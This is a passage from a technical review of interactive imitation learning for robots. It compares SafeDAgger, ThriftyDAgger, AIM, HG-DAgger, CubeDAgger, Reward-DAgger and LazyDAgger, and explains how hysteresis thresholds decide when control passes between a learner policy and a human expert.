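After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly on its own. Plain DAgger, which added the same number of examples drawn at random from its own runs, improved more slowly. SafeDAgger changed both the choice of examples and the handovers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In another run, the classifier predicted the discrepancy one second ahead, with similar results. A human driver would need a warning like this, and often a longer one.

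### Why action discrepancy can mislead

Menda and colleagues compared doubt with the true discrepancy, which is what a perfect SafeDAgger classifier would predict. A better classifier would therefore not remove the weaknesses they found in discrepancy.

One weakness is chance agreement, which appeared in the pendulum test. Suppose an untrained learner pushes too far left in one part of the state space and too far right in another. If the learner's and expert's policies both change smoothly from state to state, their actions must match along some boundary between the two parts, even though the learner has learned nothing there.

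Exact agreement would do no harm for that one step, but the rule also accepts near agreement. With τ = 0.1, the torques may differ by up to 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. An error of that size may be enough to lose control of the pendulum when it is close to the limit of what the expert can recover from.

The designer's choice of what to compare can also make a dangerous state look safe. Zhang and Cho left the brake out of their discrepancy. If the car in front stops and there is no room to change lanes, the expert brakes and steers straight. A learner that also steers straight but doesn't brake has a discrepancy of zero, so the state is labeled "safe". Including the brake would fix this case, but the designer would then have to decide how to weigh steering errors against braking errors.

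The opposite mistake is to treat a harmless difference as dangerous, as with the car that strays on an empty plain. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper, which needs precision when it closes on an object but not while it crosses open space. A threshold strict enough for the grasp will trigger needless calls to the expert on the way there, but loosening it to avoid those calls will let the learner fumble the grasp.

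### ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk

Menda and colleagues had acknowledged that disagreement can miss states that are both familiar and hazardous. Hoque and colleagues take up this problem and call such states bottlenecks. Their main test is a simulated peg-insertion task, in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a fixed cylinder. Every successful demonstration ends with this threading, so the ensemble has many examples of it and its members may agree closely. Yet a small error there can wedge the ring against the cylinder's side.

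ThriftyDAgger therefore adds an estimate of the learner's chance of success. For a state s and action a, define

Q(s, a) = the expected value of γᵏ

where k is the number of steps until the learner completes the task, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and a run that never succeeds counts as 0. The risk is then

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

With γ = 0.9999, the value Hoque and colleagues used, the discount hardly matters. An episode of peg insertion lasts at most 175 steps, and 0.9999¹⁷⁵ is 0.983, so the risk is close to the plain probability of failure. A smaller γ would raise the risk of states simply because they were far from the goal. With γ = 0.9, a state from which the learner was certain to succeed in 50 steps would have a Q of only 0.005 and a risk of almost 1.

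A neural network learns Q from recorded steps. If the state already meets the goal, the training target is 1. Otherwise the target is γ·Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state in the recording and a′ is the action the learner would take there. Training minimises the squared difference between Q and its target. Each state's estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so information about successes spreads backwards to earlier states. SafeDAgger's classifier doesn't use estimates for later states. Zhang and Cho had remarked that a safety policy would be closer to a function like Q if it judged a state together with an action and predicted safety at the next step.

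Unlike estimating disagreement, estimating risk requires the system to recognise when the task is complete and to have data from runs in which the learner acts alone, including failures. Hoque and colleagues recorded ten such runs after every 2,000 training steps for peg insertion, and five after every 500 steps for a real surgical robot learning to route a cable around pegs. Nobody rescues the learner in these runs, which may be acceptable when it is routing a cable but not when it is driving a car. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, make this objection to learned failure predictors in general, and add that the predictor needs retraining whenever the learner changes.

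### ThriftyDAgger's switching conditions

ThriftyDAgger combines risk with ensemble disagreement V(s), which Hoque and colleagues call novelty. While the learner is in control, the system hands over if

V(s) > δₕ or Risk(s, a) > βₕ

While the expert is in control, the system returns control if

‖a − a*‖² < δᵣ and Risk(s, a) < βᵣ

In both conditions, a is the action the learner proposes. The risk threshold for the return, βᵣ, is lower than the one for the handover, βₕ. The system sets all four thresholds from recent data.

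Suppose δₕ = 0.05, βₕ = 0.4, δᵣ = 0.01 and βᵣ = 0.2. The ring touches the edge of the cylinder, the ensemble's variance is only 0.002, and Q is 0.55. Disagreement alone would leave the learner in control, but the risk, 1 − Q, is 0.45, which is above βₕ, so the expert takes over. After a few actions, the learner's proposal differs from the expert's by only 0.004, but the risk is 0.3, still above βᵣ, so the expert continues. Control returns to the learner once the risk has dropped to 0.15, if the discrepancy is still below 0.01.

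The handover condition uses "or" because the risk network is reliable only near its training data. In an unfamiliar state its estimate may be meaningless, so high disagreement triggers the handover whatever the estimated risk. The return condition requires both low risk and low discrepancy. Low risk indicates that the learner can probably finish alone, and low discrepancy indicates that the state is familiar enough to trust the risk estimate.

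But a state can be unfamiliar even when discrepancy is low, because the learner may match the expert by chance. If the risk estimate is also too low, control returns to the learner too early. The system can correct this on the next step if the ensemble disagrees, but doing so adds two context switches.

### ThriftyDAgger with one signal removed

Hoque and colleagues tested whether both signals matter by training versions that used only one. The second task was block stacking, in which a simulated arm has to place one cube on another, with both cubes starting in random positions. Each version trained for 10,000 steps, including both the learner's and the expert's. The table shows autonomous success after training and how many of those steps the expert took.

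| Version | Peg insertion: success | Peg insertion: expert actions | Block stacking: success | Block stacking: expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 73/100 | 4,153 | 52/100 | 4,196 |
| Without novelty | 49/100 | 2,555 | 8/100 | 1,922 |
| Without risk | 49/100 | 936 | 31/100 | 841 |

Removing either signal lowered success on both tasks, and most of these differences are too large to be due to chance in the 100 test runs. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both signals are critical. But the full version also learned from far more expert actions, more than four times as many as the version without risk on each task, so some of its advantage may come from having more data rather than from asking at better moments. An experiment that stopped each version after the same number of expert actions would separate the two explanations.

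The amount of data can't fully explain the results. The version without novelty had more than twice as many expert actions as the version without risk, yet did no better on peg insertion and much worse on block stacking. Disagreement seems to have produced more useful examples per expert action than risk did.

The learners' results with an expert available support the same conclusion. On peg insertion, they succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs with both signals, 18 out of 20 with disagreement alone and 12 out of 20 with risk alone. Without the expert, both single-signal learners succeeded in only 49% of runs, so calls triggered by disagreement prevented most failures, while calls triggered by risk prevented few. Although 20 runs are not many, this fits poorly with the claim that disagreement misses bottlenecks, at least in this task. The results support adding risk to disagreement much more than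 replacing disagreement with risk.

### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is designed to learn directly when an expert watching the learner would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert judged an intervention necessary, but ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold. In another, disagreement triggered a call to the expert on a curve that the learner could already handle.

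It trains a proxy value function W(s, a), which should be high when the expert would object to action a in state s. The training states are those in which the expert has acted. In each one, the target for the expert's own action is −1. The target for the learner's current action is +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise the learner's action gets no target. The loss is the average of

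(W(s, a*) + 1)² + f·(W(s, a) − 1)²

where f is 1 if ‖a − a*‖² > ε and 0 if not. For discrete actions, f is 1 whenever the two actions differ. As the learner improves, f is 0 in more and more states, fewer actions have the target +1, and the values tend to fall.

These labels resemble SafeDAgger's, but AIM adds a temporal-difference loss so that W also reflects later states. The loss moves W(s, a) towards γ times the highest proxy value of any action in the next state, with γ = 0.99. It applies to the learner's steps as well as the expert's, so it extends W to states where the expert has never intervened. It also raises the value of states that lead to mistakes. If nothing else affected the values, a highest value of 1 ten steps ahead would give about 0.90 now, early enough to call the expert before the mistake.

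The expert watches and corrects the learner in the first two runs, which supply the data for an initial W. After that, the system hands control to the expert when W(s, a) is unusually high compared with its values in states the learner has visited. It returns control to the learner when the action discrepancy is at most ε, the learner's average discrepancy on the expert's data.

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with two rules that rely on ensembles, limiting each method to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, AIM's learner succeeded alone in 82% of test runs, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert, a neural network, succeeded in 84%. In MiniGrid, where an agent must open a series of doors to reach a goal, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert actions, while EnsembleDAgger reached 38% and ThriftyDAgger 42% with about 2,000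 each. These are averages over five training runs, using the best version of the learner from each.

A simpler test used a straight road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM called the expert only near these obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger called almost continuously. After 4,000 steps, AIM no longer called the expert, but ThriftyDAgger still did near the obstacles.

The size of AIM's lead also depends on how Cai and colleagues configured the methods they compared it with. In MetaDrive, EnsembleDAgger had a fixed variance threshold of 0.001, and the expert acted in 55% of its training steps. It therefore used up its 2,000 expert steps after about 3,600 steps of driving, compared with about 7,700 for AIM. A higher threshold would have given the EnsembleDAgger learner more experience for the same number of expert steps.

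In AIM's own ablation, removing the temporal-difference loss reduced success in MetaDrive from 82% to 57%, about the same as the ensemble-based rules. In this task, AIM therefore outperformed ensemble disagreement only when it learned to anticipate discrepancy as well as recognise it.

### Whether people intervene as AIM assumes

AIM is based on the assumption that people step in when the learner's action is too far from their own; it does not learn from records of when they chose to do so. The neural expert followed exactly that rule in the opening runs of the experiments. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no experiments with people and that they assume the expert acts correctly.

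Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested similar assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how good each state and action was. Relative to the reference policy's actions, the learner's were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People instead tended to take over after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had begun to decline. This counts against any model in which one bad action prompts the expert to step in, though the study measured the quality of the actions and not their distance from what the person would have done.

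People's corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions and people's own full demonstrations. The learners, trained by reinforcement learning, often ended up preferring different actions from the people who had corrected them, although both did the tasks well. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the learners and the people had settled on different methods, such as grasping an object from the other side. A rule based on discrepancy would keep calling the expert in such a case, and AIM would keep assigning +1 to a sound action.

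AIM's results come from an expert that behaves as the method assumes, so they are likely to be better than they would be with people. AIM may still work well with people, because a trigger can be useful without matching human habits, and people may step in later than is ideal.

### Watching for lost progress

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık built a trigger on the same signal that people seem to use. Their method, Reward-DAgger, uses a large pretrained model to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1, based on the camera images and a written instruction. The system hands control to the expert if the estimate has fallen steadily by at least 0.05 over the last 75 readings, or if it has shown no upward trend over the last 225. A steady fall might mean that the robot has dropped something, and a plateau might mean that it keeps missing a grasp. The estimate depends only on what the robot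 has achieved, so the trigger doesn't need retraining when the learner changes.

On four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs in which a trigger calls the expert and the share of successful runs in which it doesn't. At its best setting, Reward-DAgger scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other trigger tested, including ThriftyDAgger. However, ThriftyDAgger's ensemble and risk network were taken after three rounds of training, so they may not have suited the policy that produced the test runs.

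They also trained a real robot arm with human corrections. After two rounds, the policies trained with Reward-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger succeeded autonomously in 80% and 55% of runs at stacking blocks, 40% and 25% at putting a marker in a cup, 45% and 50% at moving a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl, and 90% and 80% at emptying a basket. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference on the bread task is a single run. ThriftyDAgger often called the expert during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. After every handover, the expert kept control until the run ended, so the experiment did not test a rule for returning control.

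Reward-DAgger can respond only after progress has stopped or reversed, and the robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the system calls for help. Li and colleagues therefore consider it poorly suited to high-risk settings and to failures that are hard to undo. They suggest adding a model that predicts the outcome of the robot's next actions, so that the robot can ask for help before acting.

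## The case for letting the expert decide, and for blending control instead of switching it

Ensemble disagreement, predicted discrepancy and estimated risk are all substitutes for the judgement of a person watching the robot. Human-gated schemes use that judgement directly to decide when to switch control. Blending methods combine the expert's commands with the learner's instead of switching between them.

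### Why full control should give better examples

Kelly and colleagues argue for HG-DAgger partly because people perceive a lag when control keeps switching between them and the learner. They suspect this lag made DAgger erratic in the later rounds of their simulation. DAgger executed the person's action with probability 0.85 in the first round and multiplied that probability by 0.85 after each round, so in the fifth round the person controlled only about 44% of the steps.

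An example illustrates their other concern, that switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, which should both be zero. Controller A sets x to 2y and y to 0, while controller B sets y to 2x and x to 0. Either one alone brings any state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, with A going first from (0, 1), the state goes to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, doubling at every step. If each controller keeps control for two steps at a time, the state returns to zero.

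Both arguments favour long interventions, whoever starts them, so a robot-gated system could have the same benefits. The argument specific to human gating is that the expert knows more than the learner. In the driving task, the learner received only the car's position, heading and speed, its distance from the lane edges, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb would not change these numbers, so no score computed from them could trigger a handover in response, but a human expert would see the pedestrian and brake.

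Full control does not guarantee good examples, though. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their full demonstrations. They also had four people train simulated robots with six methods. Their own method learns mainly from whether the task succeeds, with a small reward added to the steps a person controlled. It outperformed HG-DAgger, which they think imitated flawed corrections too closely. The first actions after a handover may be the worst. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that train a shared policy, describes a version of HG-DAgger that discards these actions because people may hesitate or move abruptly. This is another reason to prefer a few long interventions to many short ones.

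### HG-DAgger's doubt threshold

HG-DAgger also trains an ensemble, but does not use it to decide who acts. Its doubt score is

d = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_K²)

where vₖ is the variance of the ensemble's proposals for component k of the action. A large variance in one component can't disappear into an average here. In the earlier example of the six-jointed robot, averaging the variances gave 0.0195, but this formula gives 0.116.

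Each time the expert takes control, the system records its doubt. After training, it sets the threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of these values. With 40 interventions, it would average the last ten, which come from the policies most like the finished one. The threshold reflects what a person considered unsafe, which Menda and colleagues' hand-picked threshold did not. But because τ is a mean, unless all the averaged values were equal, some of those interventions happened at doubt below τ, and a rule that called the expert only above τ would not have triggered for them.

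Kelly and colleagues used τ to assess the finished learner. In simulation, they started it in similar states close to obstacles, some below the threshold and some above it. It had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started above. They also checked τ against maps of 40 random layouts, where it separated free road from obstacles nearly as well as any other value. In an example layout, tripling τ marked dangerous areas as safe, and dividing it by three marked safe areas as dangerous.

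The driving results are now mainly of historical interest. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same 10,000 labelled steps and added about 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest and most steadily. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little road data to draw firm conclusions.

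Much stronger recent evidence suggests that corrections chosen by a person are worth collecting. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, tested HG-DAgger on eight manipulation tasks, including four household tasks for a wheeled robot with two arms. The initial policies succeeded on their own in 25.6% of runs on average. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 runs with corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. Over those rounds, the time people spent in control per run fell by 72%.

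Training only on the expert's actions, as HG-DAgger does, also mattered. On a simulated strawberry-picking task, HG-DAgger scored 92.8%, compared with 10.8% when the training data included the learner's own actions. On a simulated task with a fridge and a radio, the scores were 90.0% and 88.0%. In both tasks, a person chose when to intervene, but a program made the corrections. These experiments compare corrections with demonstrations, not with robot-gated interventions, so they do not show that people choose better moments to intervene than an ensemble would.

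### Watching is also work

Ai and colleagues report how long people were in control, but acknowledge that they did not measure how long people spent watching. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, explains that robot-gated methods are meant to reduce the burden of this monitoring. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that without supervision there is no reliable response to unfamiliar failures.

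Human gating can cover more robots if people divide the work. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One walked among the robots, reset their scenes and pressed a key when a robot needed help, and the other made the corrections from a virtual-reality station. The final policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of runs on four tasks. However, the team also added an automatic trigger, a network trained on the moments when the first person had pressed the key, so the system was no longer purely human-gated.

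Another option is to stop collecting corrections once the learner is fairly good. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people corrected the robots during an initial HG-DAgger stage. After that, the robots learned from their own successful runs, and people only reset the scenes and recorded whether each run succeeded. With 96 robots packaging phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in this second stage. This works only where it is safe to let the robots fail.

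### CubeDAgger: mixing the actions

In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2025) objects to switching itself, whether a person or a program decides when to switch. A robot arm can hold still over a table while the expert gets ready to act, but a walking robot keeps moving, and a sudden change from one controller's command to another's can make it fall. Kobayashi therefore modifies EnsembleDAgger in three ways.

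One change adds a training term that ties the ensemble's disagreement to its threshold. On the training data, the term pushes every member's action to within the threshold of the expert's action, but discourages all of them from matching it exactly. Without this term, disagreement can be large or small depending on how the programmer set the starting weights. The term applies only to the training data, so it does not control how much the members disagree in unfamiliar states.

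The main change replaces the switch with a consensus. For each component of the action, the system executes the value c that minimises

Σₖ wₖ |aₖ − c|ᵖ

where the aₖ are the actions proposed by the ensemble's members and by the expert, and the wₖ are their weights. With p close to 1 the result is a weighted median, which ignores outliers. With p = 2 it is a weighted average, and with very large p it is the midpoint between the two most extreme proposals. The system chooses p from the spread of the proposals. A member's weight depends on its own confidence, and the expert's weight increases as the members' actions move away from the expert's.

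Suppose p = 2, every ensemble member proposes 0.2 and the expert proposes 0.8. If the expert's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in one step, the executed action moves from 0.44 to 0.56. Switching control at that point would move it from 0.2 to 0.8.

The last change adds noise to the learner's actions so that the robot visits more varied states. Each step keeps most of the noise from the step before, so the robot drifts gently instead of shaking.

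Kobayashi tested these changes on three simulated robots: an arm pushing an object, a two-legged runner balanced on its head and a six-legged walker. The experts were trained programs, and each version had 21 training runs. EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy threshold learned policies that were robust to random disturbances, but the robots performed badly during training. With a strict threshold, they performed well during training, but the learned policies were less robust. Adding the control on disagreement to the strict version improved robustness with almost no loss of performance during training. Adding the consensus as well made the policies as robust as those from the loose version, with better performance during training, and adding the noise made them even more robust. Blending therefore seems to offer a better compromise than either setting of the switch. But Kobayashi did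 not test the control on disagreement with a loose threshold, so some of the advantage over the loose version may come from that control rather than blending.

In an experiment with a real four-legged robot, a person used a hand controller to make it scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner kept control early in each run, so the person exaggerated their commands to exceed the discrepancy threshold. When control suddenly switched, those commands drove the robot into obstacles such as walls. CubeDAgger with ordinary, rapidly changing noise avoided the sudden switches, but the shaking camera image made the person feel sick. The full version of CubeDAgger was comfortable to use, and after 30 minutes of training in each of three trials, its policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. The other two methods were tried only once each because they were too hard on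 the person, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a comparison.

CubeDAgger does not save the expert any work, and Kobayashi does not claim that it does. With no switches, the burden formula gives B = D, but the expert acts at every step, so a 100-step run has a burden of 100 actions. The earlier example of two interventions with ten actions each has a burden of 4L + 20, which is lower when L is below 20. Kelly and colleagues' original complaint also applies, since the robot rarely does exactly what the expert commands.

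### Jumps at the moment of handover

Some of the abruptness comes from the controls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, studied a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands, which an expert operates with sensor gloves. Suppose the robot is gripping a drill while the expert's hand is open. If the robot copies the expert's hand as soon as the expert takes control, it opens its hand and drops the drill.

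Their remedy is to copy only the changes in the expert's hand pose after the handover, so the robot's hand stays still until the expert's moves. They measured the jump in the joint commands at handover, with 30 handovers per method on each of two tasks. With a bread clip, the average jump fell 99.8%, from 0.0438 under direct copying to 0.000068. With a drill, it fell from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Direct copying often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, but with the new method the robot kept a stable grip in nearly every trial.

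Direct copying did better at one thing, pulling the drill's trigger. Once in control, operators succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials with direct copying and in 8 out of 10 with the new method, which maps finger movements slightly differently. When picking up and placing small parts, operators were faster with the new method (42.8 seconds against 52.9) and had to repeat one grasp instead of eight over ten trials.

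This method also works without blending, when the expert takes over completely. Other systems smooth full handovers in similar ways. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a robot hand whose first command after a handover is its current pose. In Ai and colleagues' system, motorised control arms follow the learner's commands, so they are already in position when the expert takes hold. The wheeled robot moves from the learner's command to the expert's over two seconds.

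Li and colleagues also compared blending with full takeover as a source of training data. They fine-tuned the same policy on its original data plus an hour of corrections from one method or the other, then tested each version on three long tasks. Blending generally gave the best results, and both kinds of correction did better on average than an extra hour of ordinary demonstrations. They suggest that small corrections keep the robot closer to the states it reaches on its own. However, they ran only ten tests per policy.

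### Blending and takeover in user studies

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared ways of sharing control with a pretrained policy that did not learn during the study. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a simulated robot arm with two tasks, and thirteen did the same with a real arm. The executed movement was

α × (policy's action) + (1 − α) × (person's action)

When the person gave no command, α was 1 and the policy acted alone. When they did, takeover set α to 0 and fixed blending set it to 0.5. A third method, agreement-weighted blending, set

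α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two actions. If they point the same way, α is 0.998 and the policy does nearly everything. At right angles it is 0.5, and if they are opposed it is 0.002, which gives the person almost complete control.

The table also includes teleoperation, in which the person controls the arm throughout. Workload is the 0-to-100 score on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

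| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: workload | Real arm: success | Real arm: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 36.2 |
| Fixed blending | 44.0% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 75.0% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 41.2 |

The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of runs in both settings. Agreement-weighted blending had the best scores in simulation, and takeover had the best on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues tested each method against teleoperation but not against the other methods, so the order of the top methods is uncertain.

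Fixed blending clearly failed in simulation, where it was no better than teleoperation. One of the tasks required people to push steadily against the policy's chosen direction, and at α = 0.5, two equal and opposite commands cancel out. Fixed blending had the shortest average completion times in both settings, but only successful runs were counted. Both kinds of blending can also steer into an obstacle if the person and the policy try to pass it on different sides, much as a policy that averages left and right turns hits the box.

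These conditions favoured takeover. The gamepad commands were small movements from the arm's current position, so a handover could not cause the jumps that Li and colleagues measured. The tasks, such as stacking cups, also did not require the robot to keep its balance. The results therefore do not contradict Kobayashi's objection to switching control on moving robots, but they give little reason to replace a smooth switch with blending in ordinary manipulation.

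Better performance did not always come with a lower workload. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, he succeeded as often with the shared methods as with teleoperation and took 15.5% less time. Yet he rated teleoperation as less work (27.5, against 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared methods) and preferred it.

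## How a second threshold stops rapid switching

EnsembleDAgger compares its score with a fixed threshold at every step, regardless of who was in control before. If the score hovers near the threshold, control can pass back and forth many times in a few seconds, even though the robot's situation has barely changed. Control engineers call this chattering, and they had simple remedies for it in heaters and electronic circuits long before imitation learning was used in robots.

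### Why control flickers

*Relay Control*, a set of course notes on switching a heater on and off, attributes chattering, or rapid switching, to noisy measurements and a system that responds strongly to its controller. Both can occur when a learner and an expert share control. Ensemble disagreement varies a little from step to step as the camera image and the robot's pose change, so a score that averages 0.5 will keep crossing a threshold of 0.5. A strong response to the controller can cause chattering even without noise. The learner drifts away from familiar states until the score rises just above the threshold, the expert's first correction brings the score just below it, and the learner takes over and drifts away again.

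A thermostat avoids rapid switching by using two temperatures. In Dennis Bernstein's example in *Ask the Experts* (IEEE Control Systems Magazine, 2007), a thermostat set to 70 °F turns the furnace on when the house cools to 68 °F and off when it warms to 72 °F. At 70 °F, the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house is warming or cooling. This dependence on past temperatures as well as the current one is called hysteresis.

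The Schmitt trigger, a circuit Otto Schmitt invented in 1934, does the same with a voltage. In *Comparator with Hysteresis Reference Design*, Kay and Claycomb (2013) fed a noisy, slowly changing voltage into two circuits whose output should change once when the voltage passes a set level. The circuit with a single threshold at 2.5 V changed its output several times at each crossing, while the one with thresholds at 2.7 V and 2.3 V changed it once. They warn that the gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the noise, since swings of more than 0.4 V would bring the extra changes back.

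The same rule for a learner and an expert has three cases:

- If the score is above the handover threshold, the expert acts.
- If the score is below the return threshold, the learner acts.
- If the score is in between, whoever acted at the previous step acts again.

Suppose the learner is in control and the table shows the next ten scores. One rule uses a single threshold at 0.5. The other switches to the expert when the score is above 0.5 and back to the learner when it is below 0.3.

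| Step | Score | One threshold (0.5) | Two thresholds (0.5 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | learner | learner |
| 2 | 0.53 | expert | expert |
| 3 | 0.49 | learner | expert |
| 4 | 0.52 | expert | expert |
| 5 | 0.47 | learner | expert |
| 6 | 0.51 | expert | expert |
| 7 | 0.38 | learner | expert |
| 8 | 0.29 | learner | learner |
| 9 | 0.33 | learner | learner |
| 10 | 0.41 | learner | learner |

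The single threshold causes six context switches and three expert steps, for a burden of 6L + 3. The two thresholds cause two switches and six expert steps, for a burden of 2L + 6. Two thresholds give the lower burden when L exceeds 0.75. With L = 14, the rough figure for drivers taking over from an automated car, the burdens are 87 for one threshold and 34 for two.

A narrower band would work even better here. The scores up to step 6 never fall below 0.47, so a return threshold of 0.46 also gives two switches, but the learner regains control at step 7 and the expert takes only five steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds one expert step without preventing any more switches. The lower threshold would help only if the score fluctuated more or the extra expert step left the robot in a better position.

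The example also assumes that the scores are the same whoever is in control. In a real run, the expert's actions change the later states and therefore the later scores. If the expert is good at recovering, one long intervention may lower the score faster than several short ones.

When switches in both directions depend on the same score, the band limits how often control can change. After the first switch, each new one requires the score to cross the whole band. The number of switches after the first is therefore at most the score's total movement, up and down, divided by the width of the band. In the example, the scores move by 0.55 in total and the band is 0.2 wide, which allows at most three switches, including the first. With a single threshold, the width is zero, so there is no such limit.

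### Why a cost per switch calls for two thresholds

The band helps ignore noise in the score, but it would be useful even if the score were perfect, because switching itself has drawbacks.

Let G be the expected future cost if the learner is in control now, minus the expected future cost if the expert is. Both costs include the expert's time and the damage from mistakes, so G can be negative when the learner is competent. Let c be the cost of each switch. Switching from the learner to the expert is worthwhile only if G is greater than c, and switching back is worthwhile only if G is less than −c. When G is between −c and c, either switch would cost more than it saves, so control should stay where it is.

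For example, let c = 1 and G = 0.6. The expert would do slightly better than the learner, but the saving of 0.6 is less than the switching cost of 1, so the learner should carry on. If the expert is already in control in the same state, the expert should carry on. A single threshold is the right rule only when the switching cost is zero, because the two thresholds are then equal.

*Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) derives the best switching policy for a randomly fluctuating quantity that tends to drift back towards an average. A controller can run the process in a low or a high mode, and pays a fixed cost for each change of mode. Under the best policy, the value of the high mode minus that of the low mode always stays between minus the cost of switching down and the cost of switching up. The controller switches only when this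 difference reaches one of these limits.

In that analysis, waiting can be best even when a permanent change of mode would more than repay its cost, partly because the process may drift back by itself and undoing the switch would cost money again. The best thresholds therefore depend on more than whether a permanent switch would pay. Two thresholds are not always best. If one mode's greatest possible advantage is smaller than the cost of changing to it, switching pays only in the other direction. In shared control, this could mean that the expert should keep control permanently after intervening, because the learner is never good enough to justify returning it.

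Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, apply similar reasoning to a person and an automatic controller. Their switching costs grow with the square of the system's distance from its target. In a one-dimensional system, the rest of the model grows in the same way, so the comparison reduces to constants. A switch that both sides request has a cost of h for the person's part and a for the controller's. The person can also act alone to try to override the controller, at a cost of only h, but this succeeds with probability p.

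While the person is in control, a return is worthwhile only if G is below −(h + a). While the automatic controller is in control, an override is worthwhile only if G is above h/p, and an agreed handover only if G is above h + a. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, as in their experiment, and p = 0.7, the person should keep control while G is above −0.5, and the controller should keep it while G is below 0.43. The range between these values is a hysteresis band.

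Their theorem, as printed, uses a/(1 − p) where the costs require h + a. An agreed handover becomes better than an attempted override once G passes a/(1 − p), but it becomes better than doing nothing only once G passes h + a. The difference doesn't matter at p = 0.7. At p = 0.3, however, the person would get control under the printed condition once G passed 0.29, although the handover costs 0.5.

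Banik and Hovakimyan also tested their policy in a simulation in which a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, descends to a target altitude in 30 steps. Programs played both the person and the automatic controller. Their policy had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 55.3 for a rule with one threshold on the tracking error. But the single-threshold rule switched only 0.92 times per run, while their policy switched 1.8 times, so the simpler rule seems to have switched at the wrong moments rather than too often. The result is therefore not evidence that a band prevents chattering, and the case for two thresholds depends on the mathematics.

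The ideal rule sets its thresholds on G, the expert's advantage, which a robot cannot observe. A pair of thresholds on ensemble disagreement or predicted discrepancy approximates that rule only if the score tends to rise with the expert's advantage.

### LazyDAgger step by step

Hoque and colleagues brought the hysteresis band into interactive imitation learning with LazyDAgger, which modifies SafeDAgger. The algorithm runs as follows:

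1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the system divides the recordings into two sets. The learner trains on one set. A classifier trains on both and outputs the probability f that the learner's action discrepancy is at least the handover threshold β_H. A high f therefore means danger.
2. The learner starts in control. At every step, it proposes an action a.
3. If the learner is in control and f is below 0.5, the robot executes a.
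4. Otherwise, the expert chooses an action a*. The system stores the state and a* as a training example, adds random noise to a*, and the robot executes the result.
5. The system measures the discrepancy between a and a*. If it is below the return threshold β_R, the learner is in control again at the next step. If not, the expert stays in control.
6. After a fixed number of steps, the learner and the classifier train again on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

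SafeDAgger uses its classifier to decide both when to hand control to the expert and when to return it to the learner. LazyDAgger instead uses the measured discrepancy to decide when to return control.

LazyDAgger also sets β_R below β_H, so the learner has to match the expert more closely to regain control than to keep it. In simulated running and walking tasks, Hoque and colleagues set β_R to a tenth of β_H for two robots and to half of β_H for a third. In both fabric tasks they set the thresholds equal, so a gap between the thresholds can't have caused the longer interventions there.

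The remaining change is to add noise to the expert's actions. After taking over, an expert usually brings the robot straight back to familiar states and demonstrates only one way of recovering. Noise pushes the robot off that path, so the expert has to correct it from several nearby states. The dataset records the action the expert chose, not the noisy version, so the learner doesn't imitate the noise. In the simulated running and walking tasks, leaving out the noise reduced the number of expert actions, which suggests that noise makes interventions longer as well as more varied.

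### Where LazyDAgger's band can fail

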